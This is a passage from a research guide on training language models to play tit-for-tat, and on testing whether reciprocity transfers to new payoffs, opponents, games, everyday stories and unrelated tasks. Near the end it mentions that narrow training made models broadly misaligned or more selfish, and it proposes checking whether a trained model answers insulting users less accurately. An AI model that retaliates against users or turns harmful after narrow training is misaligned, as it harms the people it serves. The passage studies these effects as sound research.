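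Shaping can also lead to cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, every run reached that outcome. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the players' combined payoff, the equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating and the opponent defecting. This closely resembles Trust-and-Split, where defectors exploited cooperators.

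The main lesson for someone training tit-for-tat is that if the model goes on learning from its own points afterwards, an opponent could gradually train the retaliation out of it. A model with fixed weights keeps its strategy whatever its opponents do. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test models that had already learned to reciprocate, so it isn't known how long such a strategy would last with further learning.

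### When the extra cost is worth it

An SFT run can reuse saved examples, while an RL run has to generate the answers it learns from. Garcia Segura and colleagues used 500 rounds of play for each update of their shaper, while each of Lu and colleagues' SFT datasets contained only 400 examples in total. Using a small model keeps costs low, but RL results still vary. One recipe produced two different strategies, and two of eight Advantage Alignment runs fell short.

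There is little reason to start with RL when the model only has to output moves under plain tit-for-tat. If it still makes mistakes after SFT, either in whole games or when it reasons before answering, RL is worth trying, with a reward for matching the rule. The case for RL is stronger in negotiations and other games with messages, where no program can write the right answer. Even there, DPO may be a good option that takes less compute, since it beat GRPO in two of the three games in GameTalk.

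| Training signal | What it needs | What it determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The right answer for every history in the data | The move in the states covered, including how often to forgive | Behaviour in states the data leave out |
| DPO | Two answers to each history, a label for the better one, and a reference model | How much the odds of the better answer rise relative to the reference | Whether the model gives a legal move at all, and the exact forgiveness rate |
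| RL with a score for matching the rule | A program that checks moves, and a model that sometimes makes the right one | The move in the situations the model reaches during training | Situations it rarely reaches, and any forgiveness rate between 0 and 1 |
| RL with game points or moral rewards | A way to score outcomes, suitable opponents, and credit for later rounds if they matter | A strategy that scores well against those opponents | Which strategy that is, when several score equally well, and how it fares against other opponents |

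## Testing the strategy in unseen situations

A fine-tuned model that plays perfect tit-for-tat on prompts like its training data may have learned to reciprocate, or it may only have learned to copy a letter from one line of the prompt. To find out, a researcher can change the situation a little at a time and see where the behaviour stops. These tests run from the closest to training to the furthest from it:

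| Test | What tit-for-tat prescribes | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| New payoffs and move names | The same moves as before | The model doesn't depend on particular numbers or letters |
| New opponents and longer games | Copy the last move, whatever came before it | The model can find and use the last round in unfamiliar histories |
| Other matrix games | Copy, if the game has a cooperative move worth returning | The model can work out which move is cooperative |
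| Everyday stories | Return the other person's last act | The model recognises cooperation and defection in words |
| Tasks with no game in them | Nothing | Training left the rest of the model's behaviour alone |

A failure is easiest to interpret when the model has passed the earlier tests. If a model stops reciprocating in a story about deliveries and also stops when the researcher doubles the payoffs, the story isn't the main problem.

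Every test has to include the model before fine-tuning, because if that model passes too, the fine-tuned model's success isn't evidence of transfer.

### New payoffs and move names

Multiplying all of a game's payoffs by the same positive number leaves its incentives unchanged. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether such scaling affects how five commercial models play. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, in five languages and at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. Across 10,000 games, changing the scale alone shifted cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no number in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the instruction "You are selfish" than under "You are cooperative".

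Some of this may come from the prompts, which stated the payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation. The Arabic and Chinese versions also listed penalties but asked the model to maximise a reward. Even so, a researcher can't assume that a strategy measured with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 will stay the same when the payoffs are 500, 300, 100 and 0.

Han and colleagues also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Some models may therefore tend to use the shortcut of repeating their own last move before any fine-tuning, whereas tit-for-tat requires copying the partner's last move.

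Tit-for-tat prescribes the same moves in every prisoner's dilemma, whatever the incentives. Pal and colleagues varied the incentives by awarding 10 points for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10 + x to a lone defector and 0 to the other player. As x grew, GPT-4o switched from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger, while Claude kept the same strategy for every x below 10.

These payoffs can separate two rules that the training data may not have distinguished: playing tit-for-tat, and cooperating only when defecting wouldn't earn more. A designer might want a model to learn either one. By the formula from the first section, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns at least as much as defecting when the continuation probability is at least x/10. At x = 9 with a 20% chance of stopping after each round, always cooperating earns 50 points on average and always defecting earns 55. After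 mutual cooperation, a model that has learned tit-for-tat will therefore still cooperate, while a model that has learned the other rule will defect.

Tests can rename the moves, first with letters not used in training, then with symbols and ordinary words. If both players used the same two letters in training, the most informative change is to give each player different labels, because a model that only copies its opponent's letter will then make an illegal move.

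Tests also need to vary the wording and layout of the prompt. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares plain, moralised and risk-based descriptions of the same game, and shows the history either as a table or as a narrative. It measures the effect of each change against four fixed opponents and averages the absolute values. Averaging the signed effects could hide large changes, because a rewording that raises cooperation by 30 points against one opponent and lowers it by 30 against another would have an average effect of zero.

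Absolute values also have a drawback, because random variation always counts as an effect. With 30 games per condition, as in that design, two identical prompts could differ by about 10 percentage points on average if each game tends to be all cooperation or all defection. Running the same prompt twice gives a baseline that a real effect has to exceed.

### New opponents and longer games

Affonso's list of 13 scripted opponents is a convenient source of new partners, though some of them are nearly the same. The mirror opponent copies the other player's last move, as tit-for-tat does after the first round. Anti-mirror and reverse tit-for-tat are similarly close to each other.

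Two opponents on the list look back further than one round. "Soft majority" cooperates if the other player has cooperated more than half the time, and "gradual" answers defections with longer and longer runs of defection. A tit-for-tat player should still copy either opponent's last move. If such an opponent opens with cooperation, both players cooperate in every round unless one makes an error, so the researcher has to flip one of the opponent's moves. If soft majority defects by mistake in round 5 and returns to cooperation in round 6, a tit-for-tat player defects in round 6 and cooperates from round 7 on, while a grim trigger player would defect for the rest of the game.

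Longer games test whether the model can still find the opponent's most recent move. If training histories had up to ten rounds, the researcher could try 50 and 200. In one 50-round history, for example, the opponent could defect in 40 of the first 49 rounds and cooperate in the 50th, so that tit-for-tat cooperates in round 51. The prompt could also state that the opponent has cooperated in 20% of rounds. This figure is accurate but irrelevant to tit-for-tat, so a model that defects once it is added has learned to respond to the opponent's overall record.

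### Other matrix games

In other games, copying the last move doesn't always make sense. This table uses the payoff labels T, R, P and S from the first section.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Effect of returning a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Earns more than cooperating if the other player defects again |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Costs points if the other player defects again, but may deter them |
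| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Punishes a player who already lost points by defecting |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Can lead to an outcome that both players prefer to mutual cooperation |

A model that copies its opponent's last move in all four games has learned the copying rule. A model that copies in the stag hunt but not in Harmony or Deadlock seems to have learned something about why retaliation is useful. The researcher should decide before testing which result counts as a pass.

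With more than two players, tit-for-tat has no single last move to copy. In a four-player game, a reciprocal player could cooperate if all three others did, if most did, or if at least one did, and two-player training data doesn't distinguish between these rules. Yves, a researcher who uses moral rewards to train models on two-player games, wrote on a 2026 funding page that transfer to games with many players "hasn't worked yet".

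Evidence on two-player games is better. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found that some trained strategies carried over to other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove generalisation. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with one-shot games.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 49 small models on each of 15 games, producing 735 fine-tuned models. The training answers were moves sampled from a Nash equilibrium. Each fine-tuned model then played all 15 games, with 2,000 new sets of payoffs per game.

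The error in a two-move game is the squared difference between the model's probability of choosing a move and the equilibrium probability. The log-relative transfer score compares the average error before and after training:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{error}_{\text{before}} + c}{\text{error}_{\text{after}} + c}, \qquad c \approx 0.003$$

A positive score means that training on one game brought the model closer to equilibrium in another. The constant c keeps tiny errors from producing enormous scores.

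Suppose an untrained model chooses each move half the time, so its error is 0.25 in any game where one move is always right. After training on the prisoner's dilemma, it defects 90% of the time in every game. In Deadlock, where defecting is right, the error falls to 0.01 and the score is ln(0.253/0.013), or 2.97. In Harmony, where cooperating is right, the error rises to 0.81 and the score is −1.17.

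Training transferred more strongly between the prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise (another game where defecting is always best) than between almost any other games. Caiata and colleagues' explanation for the lack of transfer to or from Harmony is that a model trained to defect unconditionally is nearly the opposite of one trained to cooperate unconditionally.

That explanation predicts harm in Harmony, not just a lack of transfer. An average near zero could also hide harm, because improvement raises the score more than damage lowers it. With the numbers above, the average would be zero if 28% of models improved and 72% got worse. Reporting how many models improved would avoid this problem.

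Chicken, the Entry Game and Pure Coordination were the best games to train on for improving play in the other games, and Harmony, the Trust Game and the Bertrand pricing game were the worst. The best three are among the nine of the 15 games with equilibria that mix moves, while the worst three each have a single right move. Some of the broad improvement may therefore come from models learning to hedge, which lowers the error in any game with a mixed target. Scoring a player that chooses at random in every game would show how much hedging alone can achieve.

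Caiata and colleagues used two features to predict transfer to a game left out of their analysis: how evenly the equilibrium mixes the moves, and whether the best move depends on what the other player does. These features predicted transfer better than a baseline that used only the identities of the games, but the raw payoffs did not. This suggests predicting transfer from what a strategy requires of a player rather than from the payoff table. Tit-for-tat requires attention to the other player, while always defecting does not, so a tit-for-tat model could transfer quite differently from the prisoner's dilemma models here.

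### Responding to the game or shifting everywhere

*Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior*, a 2026 Princeton senior thesis, fine-tuned four models to predict how often people choose each move in two-player games. The models also had to choose moves themselves, which they hadn't been trained to do. Their choices moved closer to both Nash equilibrium and human behaviour. This didn't reflect a better understanding of the games, because the models had become less confident by about the same amount in every game instead of adapting to each game's payoffs.

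For example, suppose people choose move A 60% of the time in one game and 90% in another. A model that chooses A 99% of the time in both has an average squared error of 0.080. If it instead chose A 75% of the time in both, its error would fall to 0.023 and its score would rise, although it still wouldn't distinguish between the two games.

The same thing can happen with tit-for-tat. As before, let r be the probability of cooperating after a cooperation and f the probability after a defection. Suppose an untrained model has r = 0.9 and f = 0.8 in some new game, and after training it has r = 0.6 and f = 0.5. It cooperates less but responds to the other player no more than before. If 80% of the test cases follow a defection, adherence to tit-for-tat still rises from 34% to 52%.

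The difference r − f avoids this mistake. In this example, it is 0.1 both before and after training, while a model that had learned to reciprocate might reach 0.8. Researchers can calculate it for any test where the other party either cooperates or defects, including stories.

### A late delivery

The story needs the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, a history and a choice:

> You run a bakery and order flour from the same mill every Monday. For each order, you choose to pay (a) in 30 days or (b) at once. Paying at once costs you $100 and saves the mill $300. Without knowing how you will pay, the mill decides whether to run an extra shift, which costs it $100 and saves you $300 by getting the flour to you on time. Neither of you knows how long the arrangement will last. In the first two weeks, you paid at once and the flour came on time. In week 3, you paid at once, but the mill skipped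 the extra shift and the flour came late. How do you pay in week 4?

The four possible outcomes are worth $300, $200, $0 and −$100 a week to each side, relative to no favours on either side, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The researcher then adds that in week 4 the bakery paid in 30 days and the flour came on time, and asks about week 5.

| Strategy | Week 4, after the late delivery | Week 5, after the punctual one |
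|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | In 30 days | At once |
| Grim trigger | In 30 days | In 30 days |
| Always cooperate | At once | At once |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | In 30 days | In 30 days |
| Copy the mill's most common move | At once | At once |

The model's answer after the late delivery distinguishes tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, and its answer after punctual delivery resumes distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger, so the test needs both questions. A model that answered both at random would match tit-for-tat a quarter of the time, so the test also needs many stories. In some of them, the supplier should usually be late, because when it is usually punctual, unconditional cooperation and copying the supplier's most common move give the same answers.

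Generous tit-for-tat would sometimes pay at once in week 4. In a long relationship with these payoffs, it could forgive up to two thirds of late deliveries before the mill gained from being late, compared with one third under the usual payoffs. A researcher testing a fixed forgiveness rate should therefore use the same rate as in training rather than recalculate it for each story.

Good stories are hard to produce in bulk. In 2023, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked crowdworkers and a language model to write prisoner's dilemmas. They gave writers three conditions to justify:

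- Both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- Each party prefers to defect whatever the other does.
- One party's gain from defecting comes at the other's expense.

Crowdworkers accepted only 136 of 400 stories written by the model. Checking was unreliable too, with a false positive rate as high as 85% for prisoner's dilemmas. If 60% of a batch of stories are faulty, and a checker passes 85% of those and 95% of the sound ones, 57% of the accepted stories are still faulty. Current models may do much better than those of 2023, but it is safer to start from payoffs, as in the flour example, and write the story around them.

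A moral element can also change what a story measures. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) studies social dilemmas in which ethical norms conflict with a player's incentives. If the bakery has promised to pay at once, a model that keeps the promise after a late delivery may still have learned to retaliate.

Existing results on stories provide little evidence about reciprocity. Lore and colleagues' small model became somewhat more like its teacher in new social contexts, and Hsing and colleagues' persuasive cooperators raised cooperation in new stories, but neither study tested whether a model retaliates and then forgives. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) applied their trained versions of GPT-4o to self-driving cars and pricing, where the models' behaviour only partly followed the utility functions used in training.

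### Accidents and different people

A training set that contains only moves leaves out the reasons players defected. Those reasons often matter in everyday situations, so in a test story about a late delivery, the researcher should change the cause of the delay and keep everything else the same.

| What happened last week | Tit-for-tat's reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mill skipped the extra shift to save money | Pay in 30 days | The mill defected |
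| The mill's manager forgot to schedule the shift | Pay in 30 days | The rule ignores intentions |
| The mill ran the shift, but a flood closed the road | Pay at once | The mill cooperated |
| A different mill delivered late, and this is the first order from a new one | Pay at once | Tit-for-tat cooperates first with a new partner |

Retaliating after the flood would be a mistake under tit-for-tat, because the mill's move was to run the shift. A model that retaliates here has learned to react to bad outcomes. Strict tit-for-tat does retaliate after the forgotten shift, although many people would forgive one honest mistake. A designer who agrees with them should train a more forgiving rule, or include stories in which an apology or explanation changes the right answer.

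These cases can reveal damage that the ordinary test misses. Suppose the untrained model delays payment 70% of the time after the deliberately skipped shift and 10% of the time after the flood, while the trained model delays it 95% of the time after both. The increase after the skipped shift looks like successful transfer, but the increase after the flood shows that the trained model no longer acts on the difference between a choice and bad luck. It may also have lost the ability to tell them apart.

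The new supplier case tests whether the model keeps its record of one partner separate from another's. Even models that haven't been trained on tit-for-tat can get this wrong. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave groups of models a public goods game in which they could pay to punish each other. The models punished the wrong players, in a pattern that wasn't retaliation, and contributed slightly less when they could punish. A matrix game version of the test would replace the opponent halfway through and say so in the prompt.

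If a tit-for-tat player treats strangers as new partners and never meets the same one twice, every round is a first round, so it always cooperates and anyone can exploit it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) makes the related point that direct reciprocity can't establish cooperation when agents have no way to repay past help. It studies gossip as a substitute. Using gossip would require a rule based on reputation instead of tit-for-tat.

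### A friend-and-foe experiment

Tit-for-tat treats cooperators and defectors differently, and an experiment on Qwen3-14B suggests that this kind of conditional behaviour may not carry over easily to new topics. The researchers gave the model a favourite fruit and trained it to agree with users who shared its preference and disagree with users who didn't. The training set had about 4,000 examples, split equally between agreement and disagreement.

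The model did this well on held-out examples similar to its training data. The researchers then tested it on philosophy questions, with preferences about film genres instead of fruit. Its rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the untrained model's, whether or not the user shared its taste. The test changed both the kind of question and the kind of preference, so we can't tell which change stopped the transfer. Each condition also had only 100 questions, averaged over three runs, so the test could miss a small effect.

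In another version, disagreement made up 75% of the training examples. The model failed to learn the condition the researchers wanted to teach, and the imbalance made it less agreeable in general, including on new topics. Its agreement with users who shared its preference fell from 83.5% to 69%, and its agreement with other users fell from 72% to 67%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 11.5 points to 2.

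A second experiment trained the model to help users who shared its preferences and to refuse or hedge with those who didn't. This behavior seemed to carry over weakly from fruit preferences to political ones, but only when the prompt named the user's party. In one example, the model worked through a simple question about prime numbers and then said it didn't know the answer. The researchers judged the carry-over by reading examples and didn't measure how often it happened.

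These results come from one model and concern shared taste rather than cooperation, but they fit with the Princeton thesis, in which a uniform change carried over while adaptation to each game didn't. This suggests that if two thirds of the tit-for-tat training answers are cooperation, a model might become more cooperative in stories without becoming more reciprocal. Training one copy on balanced answers and another on mostly cooperative ones would test this, with r − f as the measure of reciprocity.

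### Tasks with no game in them

The best result for desired generalization is in *Pedagogical Games*, where harmful actions fell by up to 35%. This drop occurred after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on pairwise reciprocity games, and only when the complexity of the training environment suited the model's capability.

This is only moderate evidence against the hope that learning tit-for-tat in a two-player game will make a model generally kinder or less harmful. The evidence isn't stronger because the training didn't demonstrate tit-for-tat, "up to 35%" is a best case, and the paper calls its answers preliminary.

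The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the two families of games overlap. Suppose two players each have 10 points and may put all or none of them in a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. If both contribute, each ends with 15. If neither does, each keeps 10. If only one does, the contributor ends with 7.5 and the other player with 17.5. This public goods game is also a prisoner's dilemma, so the common pot alone can't explain the difference. The cause could be the number of players, the choice of how much to give, or the difficulty of the task. A good first test would change only the number of players.

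More practice can also make agents perform worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a curriculum of increasingly complex games reduced agents' payoffs by 27.4% in a later public goods game with punishment.

Jiao and colleagues found that training on the iterated prisoner's dilemma had unwanted effects outside the game. Their model learned to defect against a cooperative opponent, and it was consistently more selfish and individualistic on three other measures than it had been before reinforcement learning. The first measure was the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. The second was Social Value Orientation, a task about dividing resources that measures how much weight a person gives to others' welfare relative to their own (*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, 2026). The third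 was a questionnaire about narcissistic admiration and rivalry.

The allocation tasks are more convincing than the questionnaire, since a model's description of itself may have little to do with its choices. But these tasks are still close to games, so the result doesn't show that the model would treat users worse. That possibility is worth checking because training on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment, the effect studied in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

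Jiao and colleagues' result seems to conflict with *Pedagogical Games*, because one found that behavior learned in pairwise games spread to other situations and the other did not. The studies used different rewards and measured different things, which may be enough to explain the difference. Another possibility is that a model can apply "take more for yourself" almost anywhere, while reciprocity requires it to identify a partner and judge what that partner did. Neither study tests this explanation.

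The most relevant unwanted change in a tit-for-tat model would be retaliation against users. A simple test is to ask the model ordinary questions with known answers, each preceded by either a polite or an insulting message. Tit-for-tat doesn't apply here, because the user isn't a player in a game. If insults lower accuracy more in the trained model than in the untrained one, retaliation has spread beyond games.

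### Why the untrained model has to be the control

The same change in the weights can have both wanted and unwanted effects in unseen situations, and the trained model's results alone may not show which occurred. Suppose a trained model gives away 40% of the money in the Dictator Game. Training has made it more generous if the untrained model gave 20%, but more selfish if the untrained model gave 50%. A researcher who runs only the tests where improvement seems likely would also miss any harm elsewhere. For example, a model might become more forgiving in stories, which looks like an improvement, but lose the ability to retaliate in games.

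So both models should take every test, with the same prompts and settings. For reciprocity, the measure of transfer is

$$(r - f)_{\text{trained}} - (r - f)_{\text{untrained}}$$

This estimate combines four rates, so it needs more data than a single rate does. With 200 independent answers per rate, the standard error of the combined estimate can be as high as 7 percentage points, so even a 10-point change could be due to chance. With 800 answers per rate, the maximum standard error falls to 3.5 points. As with the earlier tests, the answers should come from many different prompts.

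A second control can separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The researcher trains another copy on the same histories but assigns the target answers at random, keeping the same share of cooperation. That copy sees the same prompts and answer format but can't learn to reciprocate. If it also becomes more cooperative in stories, tit-for-tat wasn't the cause.

The untrained model with the rule in its prompt remains a useful comparison for the first four tests. If it handles the flour story better than the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning wasn't worthwhile there. The researcher should also keep some stories and opponents unused until the end, because using test scores to choose between saved versions of a model makes those tests part of training.
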